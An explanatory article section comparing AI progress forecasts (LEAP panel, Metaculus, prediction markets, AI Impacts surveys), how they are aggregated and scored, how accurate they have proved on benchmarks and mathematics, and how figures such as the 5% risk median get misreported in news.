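The real panel's results are close to this. Across the questions in the first three waves for which the institute could make the calculation, 49% of the variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasts and 51% from disagreement between them. On work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, and the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from about 7% to 35%. A reader who sees only "18%" therefore misses much of the uncertainty and disagreement, even though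 the question is about an easily understood quantity only five years away.

The pooled distribution is better as a description of opinion than as a forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a forecast that is not well calibrated. The outer parts of each person's curve are also guesses, because nobody gives a value for any percentile below the 25th or above the 75th.

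### What changed between the first wave and the eighth

The Forecasting Research Institute first compared the same people's answers over time in April and May 2026, when its eighth wave repeated a question from the previous summer. Panelists assigned probabilities to levels of the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by how much they affect society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The table gives the average level each group expected AI to reach by 2040, counting only people who answered both times.

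| Group | Wave 1, summer 2025 | Wave 8, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters began below the experts and closed about half of the gap. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose the level of a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, as the likeliest. By the eighth wave, they most often chose the level of electricity. The share of experts who thought the electricity level likeliest rose from 38% to 53%.

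The scale is roughly logarithmic, so these changes are larger than they look. If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, a rise of 0.2 would mean about 60% more impact.

The averages also hide large changes in individual answers. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than a full point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The news of those months is unlikely to have given 11% of participants a good reason to expect much less from AI, so some of this movement is probably noise from people answering a vague question slightly differently on different days. Sarma and colleagues suggest that repeatedly questioning one panel may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. LEAP can use the Richter question to make some progress on separating real changes from noise, but not on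 identifying those experts. The institute told panelists that it would never settle the question, because the answer is inherently subjective, and it offered prizes only for good explanations.

### Intersubjective resolution and the disputed 23%

Some of the most important questions about AI have no official statistic to settle them, and others concern events too distant for anyone to reward the forecasters in time. Intersubjective resolution can get around this by using a panel's later answer, instead of an outside fact, to settle the question. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), co-written by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, argues for adding such measures to ordinary accuracy scores. It focuses on reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points for predicting other forecasters' judgments, so they can be scored decades before the event. But a forecaster with an unusual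 view, who may be right, scores best by reporting what everybody else will say.

LEAP's first wave included a question that the institute will settle by asking a panel. Panelists read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at most things, including writing prize-winning novels and running companies. The institute then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, in December 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

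The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. In their November 10, 2025 report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of a world most like that scenario and a 28% chance of one most like the slow scenario. They used the 23% figure as one of their main pieces of evidence that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do.

Readers on an online forum soon raised three objections. The first was that some summaries gave 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario, when panelists had only been choosing which of three scenarios was the best match. One of the report's authors quickly agreed to restore the qualification.

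The second objection was to the scenarios. Even the slow one includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so panelists who expected less had no lower option. The same author replied that the instructions allowed for uneven progress, and that other people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The reply is a fair defence of the wording, but it shows that people who chose the same scenario could have very different ideas of the future.

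The third objection was the most serious. The institute had asked for a share of votes, so 23% was not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think that candidate 90% likely to win, and nobody can work out the second number from the first. The author at first defended the probability wording by citing intersubjective resolution. A blogger who writes as titotal then took up the argument and discussed it with the institute.

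An example shows how far the readings can differ. Suppose an expert sees a 25% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it does not.

- The expert's probability of rapid progress is 25%.
- The average share of votes the expert should expect is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%.
- The single likeliest share is 10%.

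The institute's rule for such estimates penalises the squared error, so 27.5% is the best answer to the question as written. If the rule penalised the absolute error, the best answer would be 10%. Few people will probably have worked this out during a survey, after reading three pages of scenarios. The gap can also be much wider. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% because they expect about a quarter of the panel to disagree.

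By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question, but may not match what the panelists meant, since at least one of them, a superforecaster, admitted to answering as if it asked for the scenario's probability. The institute had made the same mistake in its report, so other panelists probably did too. The 23% would then combine vote shares and probabilities in unknown proportions, which rewording the report cannot separate.

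Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the question on three grounds. He argued that a direct question about the pace of progress would be impossible to score, because people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. He also argued that a panelist who will call any outcome "rapid" gives more useful information by predicting colleagues' answers than by giving an opinion, and that the report's main findings each rest on several questions. The last point is well supported. The median expert also forecast that white-collar employment in the United States would grow by 2% by the end of 2030, which is hard to reconcile with an imminent replacement of office workers. The other two points justify asking about the panel's future vote, but not leaving out the direct question. Titotal suggested asking panelists for their own probability first and then for a prediction of the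 panel, which would provide both a direct opinion and a forecast that can be scored.

In the original report, Murphy and colleagues listed the scenario question under "ground truth" and stated that no question in the first three waves used intersubjective resolution. They seem to have reserved that term for methods of scoring without a known answer, but a question that a panel will settle by vote is intersubjective in the ordinary sense.

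LEAP's date for AGI also depends on a panel's opinion, because it is the date when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. This question is better formed than the scenario question, since a majority either agrees or does not, and a probability is the natural answer. But the median of 2050 is still a forecast of when experts will agree. Someone who expects the technology in 2045 and thinks most experts will take five years to admit it should answer 2050.

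The delay could be long, because the definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and no one is likely to test them all. A footnote in the institute's account of the survey gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The top performer is a much harder standard than the main text's professional at the 90th percentile.

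### How Metaculus combines its users' forecasts

On a Metaculus question about a date, each user draws a probability distribution over the possible dates. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. For yes-or-no questions, the community prediction is the weighted median. For dates, the site averages the distributions using the same weights, then finds the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

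With four users, the weights from oldest to newest forecast are in the ratio 2.7 to 4.1 to 5.7 to 7.4, so the newest counts for 37% of the total and the oldest for 14%. The effect is much stronger in a large crowd. If all 1,741 people who had forecast the "general AI system" question by August 2025 still counted, the 56 most recent forecasts would have held half the weight, and the most recent 180 or so nine-tenths. The figure is therefore much closer to the view of a few dozen recently active users than to that of all 1,741 people. It can respond quickly to news because old forecasts carry little weight, but it can also move because different people visited the site that month, even if nobody changed their mind.

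Metaculus pays for very few forecasts, and most users compete for points and a reputation. The site scores a date forecast by the logarithm of the probability density the user assigned to the true date. Someone who spreads the probability widely gets a modest score whatever happens, while someone who puts it all on 2028 does very well if AGI arrives that year and very badly otherwise. Metaculus averages the score over the time the question was open, to reward people who keep their forecasts up to date, and also compares users with others on the same question. But nobody will receive a score on the AGI question until the event happens or the question closes. Until then, users' main reason to forecast carefully is their own interest in the subject.

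Metaculus hides the community prediction for a time after a new question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not influence later ones. Any such period ended long ago for a question that opened in August 2020, so forecasters can now see the crowd's date before entering their own, though they may not copy it.

The settlement rule strongly affects the date. Besides passing the Turing test, a "general AI system" must assemble a complicated model car from written instructions and score highly on programming problems and a broad set of exam questions. Metaculus users wrote these conditions in 2020, when the exams and the programming looked very hard. Both are much easier for today's AI, so most of the remaining wait must come from the model car and the Turing test. A lack of progress in robotics could keep the date in the 2030s even if AI were already doing most office work. The question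 may also resolve late because nobody organises the tests.

Metaculus has a second, easier question, about "weakly general" AI, that requires no robotics. In 2023, The Decoder promised human-like AI by 2026 in a headline based on that question, but the October 2031 date in the article came from the harder one. The two forecasts were about five years apart because the questions set different requirements for the system.

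### How to read a market price

On a prediction market, a typical share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If shares in "AGI before 2030" cost 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents per share and has a reason to buy, while someone who thinks it is 20% has a reason to bet against it. Their trades move the price until the two sides balance, so people read 30 cents as a 30% chance. Unlike a median, the price gives more weight to people who bet more. In principle this helps, because confident and well-informed traders should bet the most, and those who are often wrong run out of money.

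Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes 2026 as the year these markets went from an obscure hobby to a multi-billion-dollar industry. Most trading, however, is on questions that settle within weeks or months. A price on AGI is harder to read as a probability, largely because the question takes much longer to settle.

Suppose a share pays $1 if AGI exists by 2040, fourteen years away, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in 2040 is worth about 58 cents today, and a 50% chance of getting it is worth 29 cents. The trader will buy the share only below that price. A bet against AGI is also worth 29 cents to the trader. It costs $1 minus the price of the first share, so the trader will make it only if the first share costs more than 71 cents. Between 29 and 71 cents, the trader has no reason to trade, so the price can stay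 far from 50 cents even if everyone believes the chance is 50%. For a question that settles in one year, the range is only 48 to 52 cents.

A market can narrow the range by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. Markets on AGI have a further problem that is specific to the subject, because someone who expects AGI to transform the economy may not care much about winning a dollar after it arrives. That person's belief would then hardly affect the price, however well informed it is.

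Thin trading makes this worse. If only a few hundred dollars are at stake, correcting a price that is ten points wrong would earn a trader perhaps $20 or $30, many years from now. An obviously wrong price can therefore last, and a single enthusiast can create one. Manifold's AGI market uses play money, so traders lose no real savings by waiting but also gain little by being right. Its figure of 2036 is an average, so a small probability of very late dates can make it much later.

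Finally, traders are betting on how the market's organisers will settle the question. This makes little difference for an election but could matter a great deal for AGI, where a trader may profit from reading the rules closely without knowing anything about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions, and that disputes over the resolution criteria are a constant nuisance. Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question has the same difficulties with the model car and the Turing test.

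### Speed, incentives, expertise and comparability

These designs differ most obviously in speed. The AI Futures Project revised its dates in the same month as METR's report on Anthropic. A Metaculus user or a trader could have reacted within minutes. LEAP runs a survey every month but plans to repeat its recurring questions only about once a year, so a change of view about AGI may take months to appear. AI Impacts is slower still, and took 21 months to publish its researchers' answers from December 2024.

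Even a month can be too long to keep a survey open. While LEAP's eighth wave was still open, METR published a result for a new Anthropic model that nearly matched the median expert's forecast for the end of the year. Presumably some panelists answered before the result was published and others after.

Incentives for accuracy weaken as the forecast date gets further away, and no design has fully solved this. LEAP can pay for accuracy on questions about 2027, but the people who do well on those may not be good at forecasting 2050. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether short-term accuracy is related to people's long-term forecasts, which is a sensible use of a panel but will take years. The institute's fees do at least secure 45 minutes of each expert's time, compared with a median of 16 minutes in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Markets offer the strongest rewards on questions that resolve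 soon and perhaps the weakest on distant ones, where a careful trader may do best by not trading.

LEAP has the clearest claim to expertise, since its organisers chose its members and can say who they are. It is less clear how much this expertise affects the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers were small and rarely statistically significant, and that superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. The public generally expected less progress. Metaculus and the markets rely on people who choose to take part, and no one can weight them to resemble a known population.

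Some participants in forecasting platforms and markets are now AI systems. According to Astral Codex Ten, these systems equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, including in a Metaculus tournament. One founder reported that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months. As such systems spread, market prices on questions about AI may increasingly reflect forecasts made by AI.

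The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard on which several leading language models estimate the chance of AI catastrophes and update their estimates in close to real time. The models are much faster than a panel and never drop out. But their track record is on questions that resolve soon, and when the institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. LEAP relies on conditional questions for its risk estimates, and markets have trouble with them too, because markets must refund every bet if the condition is never met.

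LEAP's panel should be strongest at comparing forecasts over time, provided that its members stay. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. The matched comparison excludes people who left, so their departure cannot create a false change, but the result describes only those who stayed. Metaculus has kept the same AGI question since 2020, so its record is far longer than LEAP's, but its forecasters change constantly. AI Impacts has the longest record of the three, but it draws new people for each round, so it cannot follow the same individuals over time as LEAP now can.

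## How accurate have the figures been?

It is too early to score the forecast dates for human-level AI, such as 2042 from AI Impacts' respondents and 2050 from the LEAP panel. But many of the same people also made shorter-term forecasts about test scores, mathematical results, company revenue and public opinion, and a good number of these can now be checked. Since 2022, forecasts of what AI will be able to do have mostly been too low or too late, in some cases by decades. Forecasts of its effects on the rest of the world have missed in both directions.

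AI Impacts' 2016 round was more accurate than its next one. It asked about 32 specific milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events in 2023 and judged the overall picture "just right". In the next round, held in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT, researchers expected AI to need years before it could write a high-school history essay, but models could do so within months. On Metaculus, early forecasts about AI were clearly better than chance but worse than the site's average, and a later analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that users in a tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

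### The 2022 tournament

The most careful scoring so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part between June and October 2022, and 38 of the questions they answered had outcomes by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI. Three were about benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did, in effect, in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened, taken from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

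| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One in ten of the events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, so a low probability for something that happens is not necessarily a mistake. But here all four events happened. The Olympiad forecast was especially poor. It gave a 2.3% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of about 0.95. Ruling the event out would have scored 1, the worst possible.

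The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about green technology, which suggests that they weren't simply cautious about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

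Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public. However, the typical individual lost to two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. Many questions asked about unlikely events that then did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly, which suits both rules. (On the AI benchmarks, assuming no change would have been hopeless.)

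The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, which supports using consensus figures. But there was only weak evidence that even the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend.

### What the expert panel expected in 2025 and 2026

When LEAP began in the summer of 2025, people who followed the subject already knew that earlier forecasters had underestimated AI. Progress on benchmarks was still much faster than LEAP's panelists expected.

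An early question concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts as a score of 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. According to Todd, who is on the panel, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI had therefore passed the median forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

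In the panel's fourth survey, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, matching the forecast for 2030. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, well above both forecasts.

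The miss was this large partly because the test was small. As a reader of the institute's results pointed out, the section had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven points. A forecast of 14% amounts to two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best four models before it had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could do. The forecast was still too low, but "five years early" exaggerates the error.

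The third example is METR's time horizon, a benchmark of how long a programming task AI can complete. When the institute asked about it in April and May 2026, the best result at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two.

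The panel's longer forecast on the same measure is not yet settled, but it looks doubtful. The median expert expected AI to have an even chance of managing eight-hour tasks by 2030. Experts expected the rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4, a little more than one doubling, within eight months, but allowed another three or four years for the rise from 3.4 hours to 8, which is about one and a quarter doublings. They were in effect forecasting a sharp slowdown. Unusually, superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with a median of 2028.

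Todd's account of his own errors probably explains many of the panel's. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster and slower trends, but the faster one continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a low score is doubling at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as a gain of only two points will expect a score of 10% to reach 12% next instead of 20%.

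### Mathematics

The least accurate forecast has been the one for mathematical research. AI Impacts asks researchers when AI will be able to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", and gives as its example a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast put the chance at 50% within 27 years, or by about 2050. In December 2024, according to Todd, the date was about 2054.

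On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion. According to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, and the computing cost many millions of dollars. The forecast was therefore about 28 years too late.

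The expense of this result does not disqualify it, even if the respondents did not have a result on this scale in mind, because the survey defines a task as feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year". If anything, this definition makes the forecast look worse, since a task that a laboratory completes in September 2026 was presumably feasible some months earlier, perhaps only a year or so after the researchers answered.

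More than one result supports this verdict. Fortune (2026) describes a run of results that began when models solved five of the six Olympiad problems in mid-2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in July an Anthropic employee announced an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that, within a week of the Erdős result, human researchers had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture. Todd writes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

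The pattern was similar for more ordinary research. In 2023 researchers thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) describes First Proof, an independent test on ten new research problems. For seven of them, at least one AI system produced an essentially correct solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

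The researchers were far out, but only a small group of them answered this question. Each respondent in 2023 saw only four of the 39 tasks, so each task got about 250 answers. If the organisers divided the tasks the same way in 2024, the 2054 date comes from roughly 150 people, not the 1,580 in the survey's title. That is still enough specialists to show that the view was common.

Many respondents seem to have expected mathematics to be among the last things a machine would master. In 2023, respondents named jobs they thought would be among the last to be automated, and AI Impacts sorted these into standard categories. The most common was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Programming and mathematics have since been among the fields in which AI has advanced fastest. One plausible reason is that a computer can check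 many of the solutions, which makes them good training material.

The dates also contradict each other. A machine that can do every task can solve a famous open problem in mathematics, so the date for HLMI should not be earlier than the date for solving one. Yet the HLMI date was three years earlier in the 2023 round (2047) and twelve years earlier in the 2024 round (2042). The gap grew partly because the mathematics date moved about four years later, in a year when AI's mathematical ability was rising quickly. Even without knowing any mathematics, readers of the 2023 results could have noticed the smaller gap, which was reason to distrust at least one of the figures.

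LEAP's experts did better, though still not well. They answered in the autumn of 2025, after the Olympiad result, and their question was easier to satisfy because it also counted cases in which AI "substantially" assisted. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and only 60% by 2040. The median doesn't show that a quarter of the experts were much closer to the truth, putting the chance by 2030 at 50% or higher.

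Todd's own estimate was 7% by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Forecasts on Metaculus are harder to judge. In Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 223 users gave a 40% chance that AI would be first to solve the next of the seven problems. That is a respectable forecast of something that happened, but the figure is undated, and 40% would have been more impressive in early 2024 than in the summer of 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) had a median of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030, from just 17 forecasters. It counts a solution only if the AI system worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal has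 published the proof, so the question could resolve well after the mathematics is done.

### Forecasts that did well

The AI Digest website ran its first annual forecasting survey around the start of 2025, asking people to predict where various measures would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with the organisers. The median forecasts for benchmarks were good, although the 421 participants were neither senior nor typical. They had mostly found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and three-quarters of all participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad consequences.

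| Measure, end of 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
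| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

For three of the benchmarks, the level shown reflects the results of o3, an OpenAI model announced in December 2024. Some participants answered before the organisers added those results, so they started from much lower figures.

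The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, partly because errors in opposite directions offset each other. Participants predicted the improvement on RE-Bench and FrontierMath almost exactly. They predicted about three-quarters of the improvement that occurred on OSWorld and less than 60% of it on Cybench, but nearly twice the improvement that occurred on SWE-bench Verified. This is still a much better result than a series of errors in the same direction.

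The AI Digest group and the LEAP panel both forecast scores on FrontierMath. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest group, a self-selected crowd of junior enthusiasts, expected a score of 40% by the end of that year, and it was right. In August 2025 Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. Most of these experts therefore expected a lower score than the AI Digest group had, even though they had more evidence and were forecasting for a date a year later.

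The crowd did much worse on revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants reasoned that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would give only about $19 billion. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew about 4.8 times in one year, which hardly anyone expected.

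Participants also underestimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear danger from medium to high. They put it at 30%, and it happened. They gave a 60% chance to a similar but smaller increase for cybersecurity and 65% to one for models acting on their own, and both happened. Their forecast of public concern was three times the actual figure. Those who forecast a jump in concern had expected job losses and safety worries to catch the public's attention sooner.

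Most forecasters also expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd, who shared this view, thinks they were right. This was an easier success than the others, because national statistics rarely change much in two years. *How fast is AI going to develop?*, from the investment newsletter Klement on Investing, describes a 2026 study in which Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public for forecasts for 2030. If AI progress is moderate, the respondents expect it to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to growth. Even if it is rapid, only the AI industry's staff expect growth above 4% a year. These forecasts can't be checked yet, and some of the groups that made them have underestimated AI's abilities before.

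### Superforecasters, researchers and company leaders

Todd's article is the broadest attempt to compare the groups over the same period, the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that a good rule would have been to expect what the leaders predicted in six months to happen in six to 18 months.

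Revenue is one of Todd's clearer examples. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's fast-moving scenario, put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Overall, though, events have moved at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. Todd ranks it among the most accurate forecasts, although it described the course of events its writers thought single most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

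His ranking of superforecasters below experts has some independent support, because it matches the results on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. The favourable verdict on company leaders is less secure. Leaders seldom attach probabilities to their statements, and "six to 18 months" allows an event to take three times as long as promised. The same allowance would stretch a ten-year forecast to 30 years.

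AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much harsher picture. This anonymous website records prominent public predictions. As of August 2026 it had settled five and counted one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a success. Three of the four it counted as failures came from company leaders. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code that year, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth was an older prediction about radiologists by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

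The two assessments conflict less than they appear to. A forecast that comes true eight months late counts as a failure on the website, but Todd would consider it fairly good. The website also covers the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. With so few cases, neither source can establish how reliable company leaders are in general. They do show that the leaders' predictions often don't come true on time, but that someone who took their dates literally in 2025 would have had a more accurate view of AI's abilities than someone who ignored them.

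Judging anyone on these 18 months is also a problem because AI progressed quickly, which makes people who habitually predict fast progress look accurate. If progress had slowed, the same habit would have put company leaders at the bottom of the list and superforecasters near the top. Todd's own accuracy varied by question. His forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were much too low, his forecast for METR's time horizon seemed on track, and his median of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

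### One fast trend, many misses

A list of failed forecasts can look more damning than it is, because the failures are connected. The same improvements in AI models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and led to the Olympiad medal, so a forecaster who underestimated them would get all four wrong.

The tournament figures show how much it matters whether outcomes are independent. If the four outcomes had been independent, multiplying the probabilities would mean that experts gave the whole set a chance of about 1 in 500 and superforecasters about 1 in 32,000, which would make both groups look badly wrong. But a forecaster might see a 25% chance that AI enters a period of fast progress, and give each of the four results a 90% chance if it does and a 3% chance if it doesn't. Each result then has a probability of about 25%, much like the experts' average. The chance of all four together is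 0.25 × 0.9⁴, or about 16%, compared with less than 0.4% if they were independent. A sensible forecast could therefore be wrong on all four with only moderately bad luck.

However closely the four outcomes are linked, the chance of all of them happening cannot exceed the chance of the least likely one. For someone who held the superforecasters' views, that was the Olympiad gold, at 2.3%. Such a person could have given all four together a chance of at most about 1 in 43. For the experts, the limit is 8.6%, or about 1 in 12.

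LEAP's misses overlap in the same way. FrontierMath and the Millennium problem both measure mathematical ability, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon both measure programming, and company revenue rises partly because the models get better at such work. It is therefore more reasonable to count periods than questions. Forecasters underestimated progress in 2022, and again in 2025 and early 2026, when they had the earlier mistakes to learn from. The AI Digest group, forecasting for 2025, did not. That makes three or four tests, which is enough to suggest a tendency to underestimate AI's abilities but too few to work out how much to correct the next forecast.

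### Short-term accuracy and long timelines

A simple way to choose a date for human-level AI would be to adopt the one given by the people who forecast the last year best. The AI Digest survey lets us try this, since participants forecast both benchmark results and the date of HLMI. AI Futures Project noted that the participants' benchmark forecasts were about right and their median date for HLMI was 2030, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030.

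However, the year's results fit other dates just as well. Epoch AI divided the participants into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether an AI that scores high on tidy, easily graded tasks is close to doing real jobs. Both expect benchmark scores to rise, so no benchmark result can settle that question.

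The comparison also covered a narrow range of timelines. Ninety percent of the participants expected HLMI by 2040, so most of those with "long" timelines had dates in the 2030s. Hardly any expected HLMI as late as 2100, so the survey could not show whether people with that view forecast the near future as well as people who expect HLMI in 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants in the 2022 tournament into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero.

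Some of the tournament's medium-term questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which comes close to testing AGI timelines directly. In 2022 the experts gave a 9% chance that he would, and the superforecasters 1%.

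## How do the figures reach the news, official reports and decisions?

Most people come across AI forecasts in shortened form, in a news story or a briefing. These summaries usually give the number but often leave out the definition of the event, the range of answers and the date of the survey.

### The 5% figure in the news

In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a median of 5% across 1,321 answers and a mean of 16.2%, raised by a minority of very high answers. The question set no time limit. It also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, so the 5% is not an estimate of extinction alone.

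Many readers nevertheless saw it as one. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* left disempowerment out of its headline, and its first sentence described AI that "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". AI Impacts had asked 661 other researchers specifically about humans being unable to control AI, and their median was 10%. Gizmodo had attached the answer to one question to the event in another. (The survey's own results are odd here. Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause a disaster, so it should not be more likely than all the ways together.)

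Felton's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (2024) quoted the full wording but called 5% the "mean prediction". IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) opened with "Phew" and described an "average estimate of 5%". The 5% figure was the median. "Average" can loosely include a median, but most readers will think of the mean, which was more than three times as high.

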